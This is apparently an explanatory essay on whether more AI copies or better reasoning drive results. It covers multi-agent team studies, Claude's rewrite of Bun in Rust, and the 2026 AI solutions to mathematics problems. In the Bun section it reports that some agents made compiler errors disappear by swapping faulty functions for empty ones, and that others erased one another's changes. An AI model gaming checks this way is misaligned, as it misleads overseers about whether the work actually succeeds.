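If the success rate per attempt is *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so a problem with a tenth of the success rate takes ten times as many attempts to solve. More attempts don't help if the success rate is zero.

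In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested whether language models solve more problems when given more attempts. An open model fixed 15.9 per cent of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250 attempts at each, more than the best single-attempt system of the time. The gain depended on having tests that could identify a working repair. Where no automatic check existed, the usual methods of choosing among the answers stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

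The attempts also have to differ. Operators can add randomness to the model's choice of words, change the instructions or use several models, but attempts that share a false assumption will still fail together. An average success rate can hide this problem. Suppose a system succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts at a set of 100 problems. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success whatever the problem, 300 independent attempts at each problem will solve about 95 of them. If the system always solves one problem and never solves the others, 300 attempts at each will solve only that one.

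Someone also has to recognise the right answer. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being right, 300 attempts contain about three right answers, but picking one at random is right only 1 per cent of the time, the same as with a single attempt. Taking the most common answer helps only if the right answer turns up more often than any particular wrong one. An imperfect checker is better than none, but when right answers are rare, the wrong answers it accepts can outnumber them.

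For many problems *p* is so small that no computer could make enough attempts. Genewein and colleagues observe that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually all non-toy domains, including chess. If every position has 30 legal moves, looking ten moves ahead (five for each side) means examining 30¹⁰ sequences, or about 590 trillion. A computer a thousand times as fast could search only about two moves further in the same time.

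Chess programs win by judging positions well and abandoning most bad lines early. Genewein and colleagues attribute breakthroughs in general to this kind of improvement in search. In the formula, more computing raises *k*, and better judgement about where to look raises *p*. Raising *p* from one in a million to one in a hundred helps as much as using a computer 10,000 times as fast.

### Dividing one job between many copies

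Repeated attempts leave the job whole. Dividing it can make it finish much sooner, but only as far as the parts can proceed at the same time. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) state it in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, a survey that compares AI systems with conventional computers. If a fraction *f* of the work can be divided equally among *n* workers, and the rest has to happen in sequence, then

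speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If a job needs 100 hours from one agent and 90 of those hours can be divided, a thousand agents finish the divisible part in about five minutes, but the other 10 hours remain. The job takes 10.09 hours, so a thousand agents are only 9.9 times as fast as one. A hundred agents would take 10.9 hours, so the other 900 save about 50 minutes. No number of agents could finish in less than 10 hours. Making more of the job divisible would help far more than adding agents, because if 99 per cent of it were divisible, a thousand agents would be 91 times as fast as one.

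The limit applies to how quickly a single job can be finished. When there are many separate jobs, the number finished in a given time can still rise in proportion to the number of agents.

Amdahl's law also assumes that workers spend no time coordinating. Suppose that each agent in the example adds six minutes of coordination, handled by a single manager one agent at a time. Thirty agents then finish in 16 hours: 10 for the sequential part, 3 for the divided part and 3 for coordination. No other team size would be faster. A thousand agents would need 100 hours for coordination alone and would finish later than one agent working by itself.

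If every agent talks to every other, the work of coordinating them can grow even faster. A team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 8 agents have 28 pairs and 32 have 496. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used around 10,000 agents for its final Navier–Stokes proof. A group of that size has nearly 50 million possible pairs. Large teams therefore need a structure in which most agents don't have to deal with most of the others.

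### Teams of agents against a single agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how these benefits and drawbacks balance in practice. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, both alone and in four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, a coordinator directed the agents, the agents debated among themselves, or both. The instructions, tools and total computing budget stayed the same, so the agents in a team had to share the computing budget that a single agent had to itself.

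| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

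The best teams raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, a relative increase of about 81 per cent. Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, the relative change was −0.3 per cent.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a company while another goes through its official filings and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator can then combine what they find. But making an object in Minecraft requires looking up the recipe, putting the materials in place and crafting the object, in that order. When a coordinator gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, only the third did necessary work, and the other two used up the shared budget on messages.

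Agents that worked separately did worst overall, with an average success rate of 37.0 per cent, compared with 46.6 per cent for a single agent. Their set-up had no step for comparing answers or voting, so they were in effect making repeated attempts without a checker, each with only part of the budget.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents usually make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time, because there is less room to improve and coordination still adds overhead. This rule was right for 94 per cent of the combinations of model and task on which they checked it. Office tasks are a partial exception, since a single agent already succeeded well over 45 per cent of the time and debating teams still did slightly better. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the journal version of the study, calls the threshold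 a practical rule for choosing a set-up and not a universal principle. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, no team had more than nine agents, and the software and command-line results rest on only 20 tasks per combination.

Those models had not been specially trained to work in their teams. Zarov and colleagues trained a model to do so. In their system, a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, all running on the same model, and they work through a message board and shared files. Training rewarded the whole organisation for its result. After training, the full team beat a single agent on 12 of 16 tests, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. On a test of olympiad-style proofs its score rose from 23.8 to 39.0 per cent, but it gained nothing on coding. Two models without this training did worse in the same organisation than alone on 12 of the 16 tests,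 so working in a team seems to be a skill that a model can learn.

Zarov and colleagues then asked whether the gain came from teamwork or just from more computing. When they let a single agent use as many tokens as the whole team, it recovered about four-fifths of the gain. Making eight independent attempts and selecting one scored about as well as the team. Most of the improvement in quality therefore came from the amount of thinking. Working in parallel mainly saved time. By their calculations, the team reached these scores about three times as fast as the single agent and nearly twice as fast as the independent attempts.

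Diyi Yang, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the best coding agents in her group's study lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared the work. She attributes the loss to poor coordination rather than poor coding.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, studied how the number of agents on a software team affects how many tokens they use. The title refers to a book by the engineer Frederick Brooks, who argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Wu and colleagues had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue. The number of tokens per agent was usually lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

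The total number of tokens still rose with the size of the team, so a single agent was always cheapest. A team of eight, or any other size, would be worth the extra money only if it finished sooner or did better work, and the experiment didn't measure how either changed with team size. In a separate test on five applications, Wu and colleagues organised agents around a coordinator and compared them with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team completed 85.7 per cent of the required functions and Claude Code completed 82.0 per cent, using about the same number of tokens. The team took a third longer on average, mostly because of one slow application. With only five applications, the difference in quality could easily be due to chance.

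### How Claude rewrote Bun in eleven days

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once on the half-million-line rewrite that Genewein and colleagues list among AI's feats, although the evidence above suggests that software is a poor candidate for large teams of agents. They rewrote Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript software. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, describes the project in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

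Bun consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, which requires programmers to release memory that the program no longer needs. Mistakes in doing this had caused many crashes and memory leaks. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have taken about a year to rewrite it by hand. Claude did it in 11 days in May 2026, and the computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Three engineers at $120 an hour would cost roughly $720,000 a year.

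Before translating any code, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude wrote the decisions in a guide. Other copies of Claude went through the code to record how long the program needed each piece of data. Sumner then tried the process on 3 files before starting it on all 1,448.

For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the proposed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that the compiler had accepted but that would have freed the same memory twice.

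At its fastest, the team wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. "Absolutely none of it worked yet," Sumner writes. By the third day the agents had moved on to fixing about 16,000 compiler errors, and they spent most of the remaining time getting the program to run and pass its tests. Counting lines would have made the project look almost finished when most of the work was still to come.

Within minutes, agents working in the same folder were running commands that hid or erased one another's changes, so Sumner banned those commands. The work then went too slowly, so he divided it among four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each. Later, some agents removed compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He mostly corrected the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself.

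#### Why the job could be divided and checked

The old program already defined what the new one should do. Sumner asked for a close translation that kept the same structure, so an agent could translate its file without first agreeing on a design with 63 others. The guide covered most of the questions they would otherwise have had to discuss. Yang's pairs of agents had to coordinate with each other, whereas the Bun agents mostly followed an existing plan.

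Checking was also unusually easy. The compiler listed errors file by file, so the work of fixing them could be split into thousands of small jobs. Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, and examined what the program did, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. They made almost 1.4 million checks on Linux. In two days the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23, and Sumner merged the new code once every test had passed on all six versions of Bun for different computers. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

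Repeated attempts help much more when a job is split into small parts and each part is checked. Suppose an agent translates a file correctly 99 per cent of the time. Without checks, the chance of getting all 1,448 files right is 0.99¹⁴⁴⁸, or about one in two million, so repeating the whole job until every file was right would take about two million attempts on average. If a perfect checker examined each file and the agent could make up to three independent attempts at it, the chance of getting every file right would be about 99.9 per cent. The agent would do only about 1 per cent more translation work than in a single pass through the files.

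#### What the tests missed

Real tests are imperfect, and Sumner counted 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished versions of a program, so the instruction was left out too. Sumner's team has fixed all 19 faults.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objected more generally: if the tests were good enough to show that a million lines of unreviewed AI code were safe, why hadn't they caught the bugs in the old version? (reported in 机器之心, *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒*, 2026). In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he says the main problem with Bun had been the quality of its code.

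Kelley is right that passing the tests shows only that the new program behaves like the old one in the cases the tests cover. The translation even preserved an old counting error, which was discovered only when Rust stopped the program instead of letting it write to the wrong place in memory. But Rust's compiler also checks for a different class of mistakes, and by July the new version had fixed 128 bugs that were still present in the last Zig release. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes.

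The new code was soon in wide use. Claude Code has run on it since June, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the program. Agents had written the code quickly, but deciding what to release still took time. The first stable release for everyone else came only on 20 August (*Bun 1.4*, Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), more than three months after the 11-day rewrite ended. That release also included many new features, so the rewrite may not explain the whole delay. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen), a long-time user complained of repeatedly missed dates and counted more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision.

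### Three questions to ask about any task

Three questions give a good idea of what more copies or more attempts can achieve:

1. Can the task be split into parts that need little from one another?
2. Can someone, or some program, check a result cheaply?
3. Does a single copy ever succeed?

| Task | Can it be split? | Is it cheap to check? | Does one copy ever succeed? | What is likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
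| Translating Bun | Yes, file by file | Yes, with the compiler and tests | Yes, on a single file | A large team |
| Making an object in Minecraft | No, the steps depend on one another | Yes, the object appears or it doesn't | Yes, more than half the time | One agent and a few attempts |
| Designing AI tests for METR's staff | Yes, each design is separate | No, the staff have to judge each one | Not in METR's trial | A better model |

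If a task can be split but is hard to check, more copies mostly add to the backlog of unchecked work. Extra copies can still make separate attempts at a whole task that is easy to check but can't be split, provided the answer to the third question is yes.

The third question applies to the parts of a task as well as the whole. A single copy of Claude might never translate all of Bun correctly in one attempt, but it could translate a file, which was enough to get the whole project translated. A hard problem may also become solvable when someone finds a way to break it into steps a model can manage. More copies help find those steps only if one of them sometimes succeeds.

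A few failures don't prove that the success rate is zero. After 100 independent failures, the rate is probably below 3 per cent, because a system with a 3 per cent chance per attempt would fail 100 times in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. Another 300 attempts would very likely produce at least one success if the true rate is 1 per cent, but none if it is zero.

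## Testing quantity against quality on the mathematics of 2026

In 2026 AI systems solved dozens of mathematical problems that had been open for years, some for more than a century. Developers might have achieved this by running enormous numbers of copies, or each copy might have become a much better mathematician. Most solutions should have needed a huge team or a huge budget if the number of copies explains the results, while single copies should often have succeeded on a small budget if better reasoning does. Three cases from that autumn help separate these explanations because they differ in how many copies ran and how much people helped.

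### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, meaning that the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

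The institute's description has four versions. A and B state that the flow always stays smooth, while C and D state that it can break down. On 8 September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of both C and D. In the proof, a smooth external force acts on a fluid at rest. The fluid spirals into an ever thinner vortex whose speed becomes infinite while its energy stays finite. This settles the prize problem, but it doesn't show whether a flow could break down without an external force.

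OpenAI began on 1 September by giving groups of agents all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours, proving that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, can break down even without an external force. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. The staff also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to share each group's most useful ideas with the others.

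The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would do about 100 years of work for one agent, so using many agents clearly saved time, but it is less clear whether the proof required so many. OpenAI doesn't describe a trial that gave a smaller group the same total computing, and in the experiment by Zarov and colleagues, a single agent with a team's token budget recovered most of the team's advantage.

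According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents' proof also relied heavily on work by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had shown how to combine an infinite series of smooth flows into one that breaks down. Their method required an external force that was not smooth, so it did not meet the prize conditions. The agents found a way to make the force smooth.

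#### The dispute over the timeline

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related problems with several companies' models. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under an external force. OpenAI heard about their progress, and the two mathematicians published early, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

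According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had sent its prompt only after learning about the pair's work. According to Quanta Magazine, he also appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to what the pair had done with OpenAI's models.

OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, and says it heard on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely. It acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with an external force.

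The dispute matters here because a good hint can replace a lot of searching. Even someone who hears only that a problem has been solved learns that it is worth a large budget. OpenAI says its staff set some agents to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to prove that it breaks down, which suggests that the staff did not know the answer in advance.

### 372 results, mostly from one agent each

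On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. It had posed about 4,000 problems to its internal model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). This time most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent rather than from a large team, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can subscribe to.

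*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly converts those three hours into 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million for each of its 10,000 agents. So a typical October result took about as many tokens as one of those agents used.

The main exception was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Both concern the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis states that they are all on its centre line. OpenAI's 199-page proof excludes them from the outer eighth of the strip on each side. Mathematicians had previously excluded them only from a narrowing sliver. OpenAI said that it did not use its standard procedure for this result, and Leech and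 colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours.

The success rate of 372 in 4,000, about one in eleven, includes partial results. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 234, or one in seventeen of the 4,000 it posed. For another 27 per cent, the model had solved special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the results. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

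"A single agent" describes only the attempt that worked. Other attempts at the same problem may have failed, and if many did, the computing cost of a result would be higher than the published average.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of related functions. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Claude formalised the argument, and that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library verified it.

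Alpöge's letter announcing the proof gives some idea of who did what. He chose to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a much simpler "toy" setting, then found the right counterpart of that setting in the full problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, the proof needed a chain of steps called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be, a choice that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline of the advances starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the finished proof on 16 November, about six weeks later.

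A professional number theorist had therefore chosen the route before Claude completed the hardest part. The amount of computing and the number of copies of Claude involved are poorly documented, so the proof is weak evidence about whether a large team was necessary. It is better evidence of quality, because Alpöge is an expert and describes Claude as a collaborator that was ahead of him.

### Counting the solved problems

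In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) tried to measure how unusual the year had been. He needed a list of important problems that didn't depend on what AI companies chose to announce. With help from Anthropic's model Fable, he searched zbMATH Open, an index of mathematical papers, and ranked open problems by how often titles and abstracts mention them. For each rank, he then counted how many problems mathematicians had solved in the past and how many had been solved since May 2026 by AI alone or by people using it heavily.

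| Rank of the problem | Solved 1975–2025 | Share solved per year | Solved since May 2026 | Share solved, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% |

In six months, 32 of the top 100 problems were solved, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. The yearly rates for 2026 assume that the six-month pace continues, but it may not, because easier problems tend to be solved first.

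The ranking measures how much people write about a problem, which is only a rough guide to how hard or important it is. A problem with a distinctive name is easier to find in a search, and one that everybody considers hopeless may inspire few papers. But the ranking filters out obscure problems. In October 2025 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that turned out to be in the literature already. Very few people had been paying attention to those problems, and a problem in the top 100 is unlikely to be so neglected.

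### What a solution costs

Binder also estimated the computing used to find each solution. The companies publish little about this, so he relied on indirect clues, which were sufficient for only nine ordinary solutions. Their mean cost was about $110. At the same price per operation, the cheapest would have cost about $7 and the most expensive about $330. He treated Navier–Stokes as an outlier and put its cost at $2.7 million, roughly 24,000 times the mean. Including it would have raised the mean to about $270,000.

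Binder's Navier–Stokes figure agrees reasonably well with others. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried that week would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share of that would be $6.5 million, but a public price normally includes a profit, while Binder estimated only the cost of the computing.

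The $110 figure is much less certain. Nine solutions are a small sample, and companies may be readier to publish details when the cost is impressively low. The figure also leaves out failures. In the October release there were nearly ten unsolved problems for each result. If OpenAI spent as much on each of those as on a solved one, then

cost per result = $110 × 4,000 / 372 ≈ $1,200.

If a failure cost ten times as much as a success, because the agent kept going until it ran out of time, the cost per result would be about $11,000.

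Results are hard to interpret when a company doesn't reveal how many problems it tried. In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems, using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total, or about $200 per problem (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Willison pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without success. theHigherGeometer (2026) later passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500. If the rumour is true and the failures cost as much as the successes, each solution cost about $10,000, counting the failures.

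Even $11,000 is cheap for research. Binder assumes that a successful human attempt takes at least as much work as an average paper, which he estimates at 0.37 years of full-time research. At $100,000 a year, that comes to $37,000, not counting failed attempts. Many famous problems took far longer, such as Fermat's last theorem, on which Andrew Wiles spent seven years.

### Whether numbers, selection or better reasoning explains the results

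The low costs are strong evidence that the number of agents is not the main explanation. The October results came from the model that OpenAI had used on Navier–Stokes, or a later version of it, and that model usually needed only one agent and a few hours. Copying a model was just as easy in 2025, when AI's most celebrated achievement in mathematics was a gold-medal score at an olympiad for school students. Models have improved enormously since then, which probably explains more than the number of copies does. A cleaner test would be to run 10,000 agents of an older model on the same problems.

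The mix of results also doesn't look like the product of brute force. A machine that mainly tried one possibility after another should do best at finding counterexamples, because a single example can disprove a general claim. But only 21 per cent of the October results were counterexamples. Binder found that counterexamples make up about a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the problems people solved over the past decade.

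Many of the proofs may nevertheless only combine known techniques in new ways. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American's prediction that mathematicians will need months to find out how many contain important new ideas. Experts have already examined the quasi-Riemann proof. It needed no new concepts, and one expert called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

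Finding the right combination still takes judgement. Suppose a proof requires three techniques out of a thousand. There are about 166 million ways to choose three, so even 10,000 agents would each have to try more than 16,000 combinations to cover them all. A single agent that succeeds within a few hours must be ruling out nearly all of them without trying them. A model that has read most of the literature has an advantage over a person who knows one field well, but remembering the techniques isn't enough to see which fit together.

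Selection explains part of the impression the October release made. Readers saw 372 successes and could easily conclude that the model can solve almost any open problem, although it failed on about ten out of eleven. OpenAI had also tried every open Millennium problem in September and settled only one, though it moved agents away from the others before they had much time to work on them.

Selection can't explain the proofs themselves, because a copy has to produce a proof before anyone can select it. Repeating attempts helps only if each one has some chance of success, and on most of these problems that chance was too small to yield visible results until 2026. One in eleven is also not a poor rate by human standards. The world's mathematicians used to solve about one in a hundred of the problems on Binder's list each year, although his list differs from OpenAI's.

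The Riemann hypothesis is also hard to dismiss as a famous problem that happened to be easy for AI. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, as arguing that people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as the sign of dangerously capable AI. Yudkowsky considers the doubt reasonable for the earlier results. Binder's table supports him, since AI's success rate was no lower for the most famous problems than for the rest, though Binder suggests that companies may have put extra effort into the famous ones.

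Better reasoning by each copy therefore explains most of the year's mathematics. Using many agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof within days and may have been essential to it, but the numbers helped only because each agent was already good enough to contribute.

### Mathematics has an unusually good checker

A success rate of one in eleven is excellent if somebody can tell which answers are right. Checking answers is easier in mathematics than almost anywhere else, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* points out that judging a proof written in ordinary language is laborious and error-prone even for experts. Lean removes most of that labour once someone has translated the proof. Binder estimates that the translation costs about $940 on average, more than eight times as much as finding the solution. A person also has to confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians wanted to prove.

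Checkers also help developers train models, because a model can attempt millions of proofs or programs and learn from whether each one works. This is harder where correctness is less clear-cut, as in creative work or ethics, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to carry over to anything developers can test conclusively, including improvements to AI. That would cover a great deal of engineering, but much less of politics or management.

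Suppose an AI system wrote business strategies for 4,000 companies and 372 of them were brilliant. If the other 3,628 looked just as convincing, each company would have about a one-in-eleven chance of having a brilliant one, and it might take years to find out. If the system instead reported finding no good strategy for the others, the 372 would be extremely valuable. So in a field without a checker, a system's usefulness depends heavily on whether it can detect its own failures. The mathematics of 2026 is weak evidence about this ability, because Lean and human readers can catch mistakes that the model misses.

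## Deciding how much breadth superintelligence requires

The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence of quality, but mathematics is only one field. Definitions of superintelligence differ on how many other fields a system must master. Four influential ones all require breadth but measure it differently.

### Bostrom's domains and the *Levels of AGI* grid

Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" doesn't specify how many domains are required. "Virtually" allows a few exceptions, so a system that surpassed everyone at everything except wine tasting could still qualify, and "of interest" excludes skills that nobody cares about. Systems that fall short only on breadth belong to Bostrom's category of "domain-specific" superintelligences. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes these as vastly surpassing people in particular domains but useless outside them. Erler and Müller's examples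 are AlphaZero, a Google program that plays Go, chess and shogi, and Deep Blue, which they note is narrower. They think that domain-specific superintelligences alone could threaten many occupations.

Morris and colleagues turn the same distinction into a grid. The rows are their levels of performance. The columns are "Narrow", for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and "General", for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. AlphaFold, AlphaZero and the chess program Stockfish are at the top of the narrow column, as "Superhuman Narrow AI". The top cell of the general column, "Artificial Superintelligence", was empty when they wrote.

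To reach a level in the general column, a system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues do not specify exactly how many. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Physical skills add to a system's generality, but a system can reach any level without them.

Morris and colleagues' grid rates the quality of a system's output, regardless of volume. They put the image generator DALL-E 2 at "Expert", two levels below "Superhuman", because it made better pictures than most people can draw. Even "Expert" looks generous, because that level is supposed to mean matching the top tenth of adults who have the skill, and most people can't draw well.

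*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports the criticism that two columns make generality all or nothing. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead uses five levels of generality, with the highest for an agent that can do every kind of human cognitive task. More levels make it easier to describe a system like AlphaZero, which is broader than Deep Blue but far from general.

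### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) avoids choosing a list of domains by including every task that a computer could in principle simulate. In each task, the agent receives an observation and a reward, chooses an action, then receives the next observation and reward. Its intelligence is

score = sum over all tasks of 2⁻ᴷ × *V*.

Here *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in the task, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the task. A string of a trillion zeros has a small *K* because a very short program can print it, while a trillion random digits have an enormous *K*. Each extra bit halves a task's weight, so a task with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit description has a weight of about one-billionth. Legg and Hutter favour simple tasks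 because they want to reward agents that prefer simple explanations.

Deep Blue earns nearly the maximum reward at chess but little on other tasks, and chess has a small weight because it is complicated. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue's score would be "very low". A crude program that records which action has been best rewarded after each observation, and acts at random a tenth of the time, would score higher by exploiting simple patterns in a vast number of tasks.

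Superhuman throughput hardly affects this score. Reward is capped, so no amount of success at one task can make up for failing at the rest. The agent and the task also take turns, so an agent that replies in a millisecond scores the same as one that takes a year to give the same reply. However, an agent that learns a task in fewer turns can score higher.

The score is a theoretical tool, because no program can calculate *K* for every task. The weights also depend on which programming language the descriptions are written in, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls this choice "highly nontrivial". Legg and Hutter point out that switching between reasonable languages changes *K* by no more than a small constant. But *K* is an exponent, so a language that shortens the description of chess by 20 bits multiplies the weight of chess by about a million. Two researchers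 who use the same formula with different languages could therefore disagree about which of two agents is more intelligent.

### DeepMind's bar

Genewein and colleagues adopt the Legg–Hutter score's idea that intelligence is a continuum, then describe informally how far along it a superintelligence should be. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010. It must do this on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity, in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that means beating 200,000 person-years of work in about one year.

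The definition has a cut-off date because technology makes people more capable. Without it, the experts could first build a superintelligence and then ask it to do the task, so no machine could ever outperform them. Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition without a fixed date, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of people no longer improves its results. They decided against it because it might be much harder to meet, and because it could wrongly suggest that people had become obsolete, when someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

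Genewein and colleagues write that AlphaFold and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, do not count as superintelligent because each is superhuman in only one domain. A system that reached expert level across a broad range of tasks, but no higher, would fall between AGI and superintelligence as they define them.

### The three cases under each definition

| Definition | Generated media | Automated factories | Large datasets |
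|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest | Fails, with one domain and quality close to ordinary human work | Fails, with one domain and mostly slow adaptive robots | Fails, though AlphaFold could be a domain-specific superintelligence |
| Morris and colleagues: superhuman on most cognitive tasks | Narrow; they rated image generators "Expert" in 2023 | Adds physical skills, which the grid does not require | Narrow; they rate AlphaFold "Superhuman" |
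| Legg and Hutter: reward summed over all computable tasks | Very low for a system that only makes media | Very low for a robot with one job | Very low for a system that only predicts protein shapes |
| Genewein and colleagues: beats tens of thousands of experts on virtually all tasks | Fails on breadth | Fails on breadth | Fails on breadth; they exclude AlphaFold by name |

These verdicts are for systems that do only the work in their column. Claude has searched a protein database, rewritten Bun and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a tester has to judge it on everything it can do, not just the database search.

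### How the scoring rule can change the verdict

A long list still has to become a verdict, and the obvious way to do that is to take an average. Suppose that testers score a system in 100 domains, where 1 is the level of a human expert. It scores 0.5 in 99 domains and 1,000 in the last one. Its average is

(99 × 0.5 + 1,000) / 100 ≈ 10.5,

or more than ten times expert level, although it is only half as good as an expert almost everywhere. Throughput is the likeliest source of a score like 1,000. Accuracy can't go above 100 per cent, but a translation service can easily produce a thousand times as many pages as a translator.

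Compare this lopsided system with an even one that scores 2 in every domain:

| Scoring rule | Lopsided system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10.5 | 2 |
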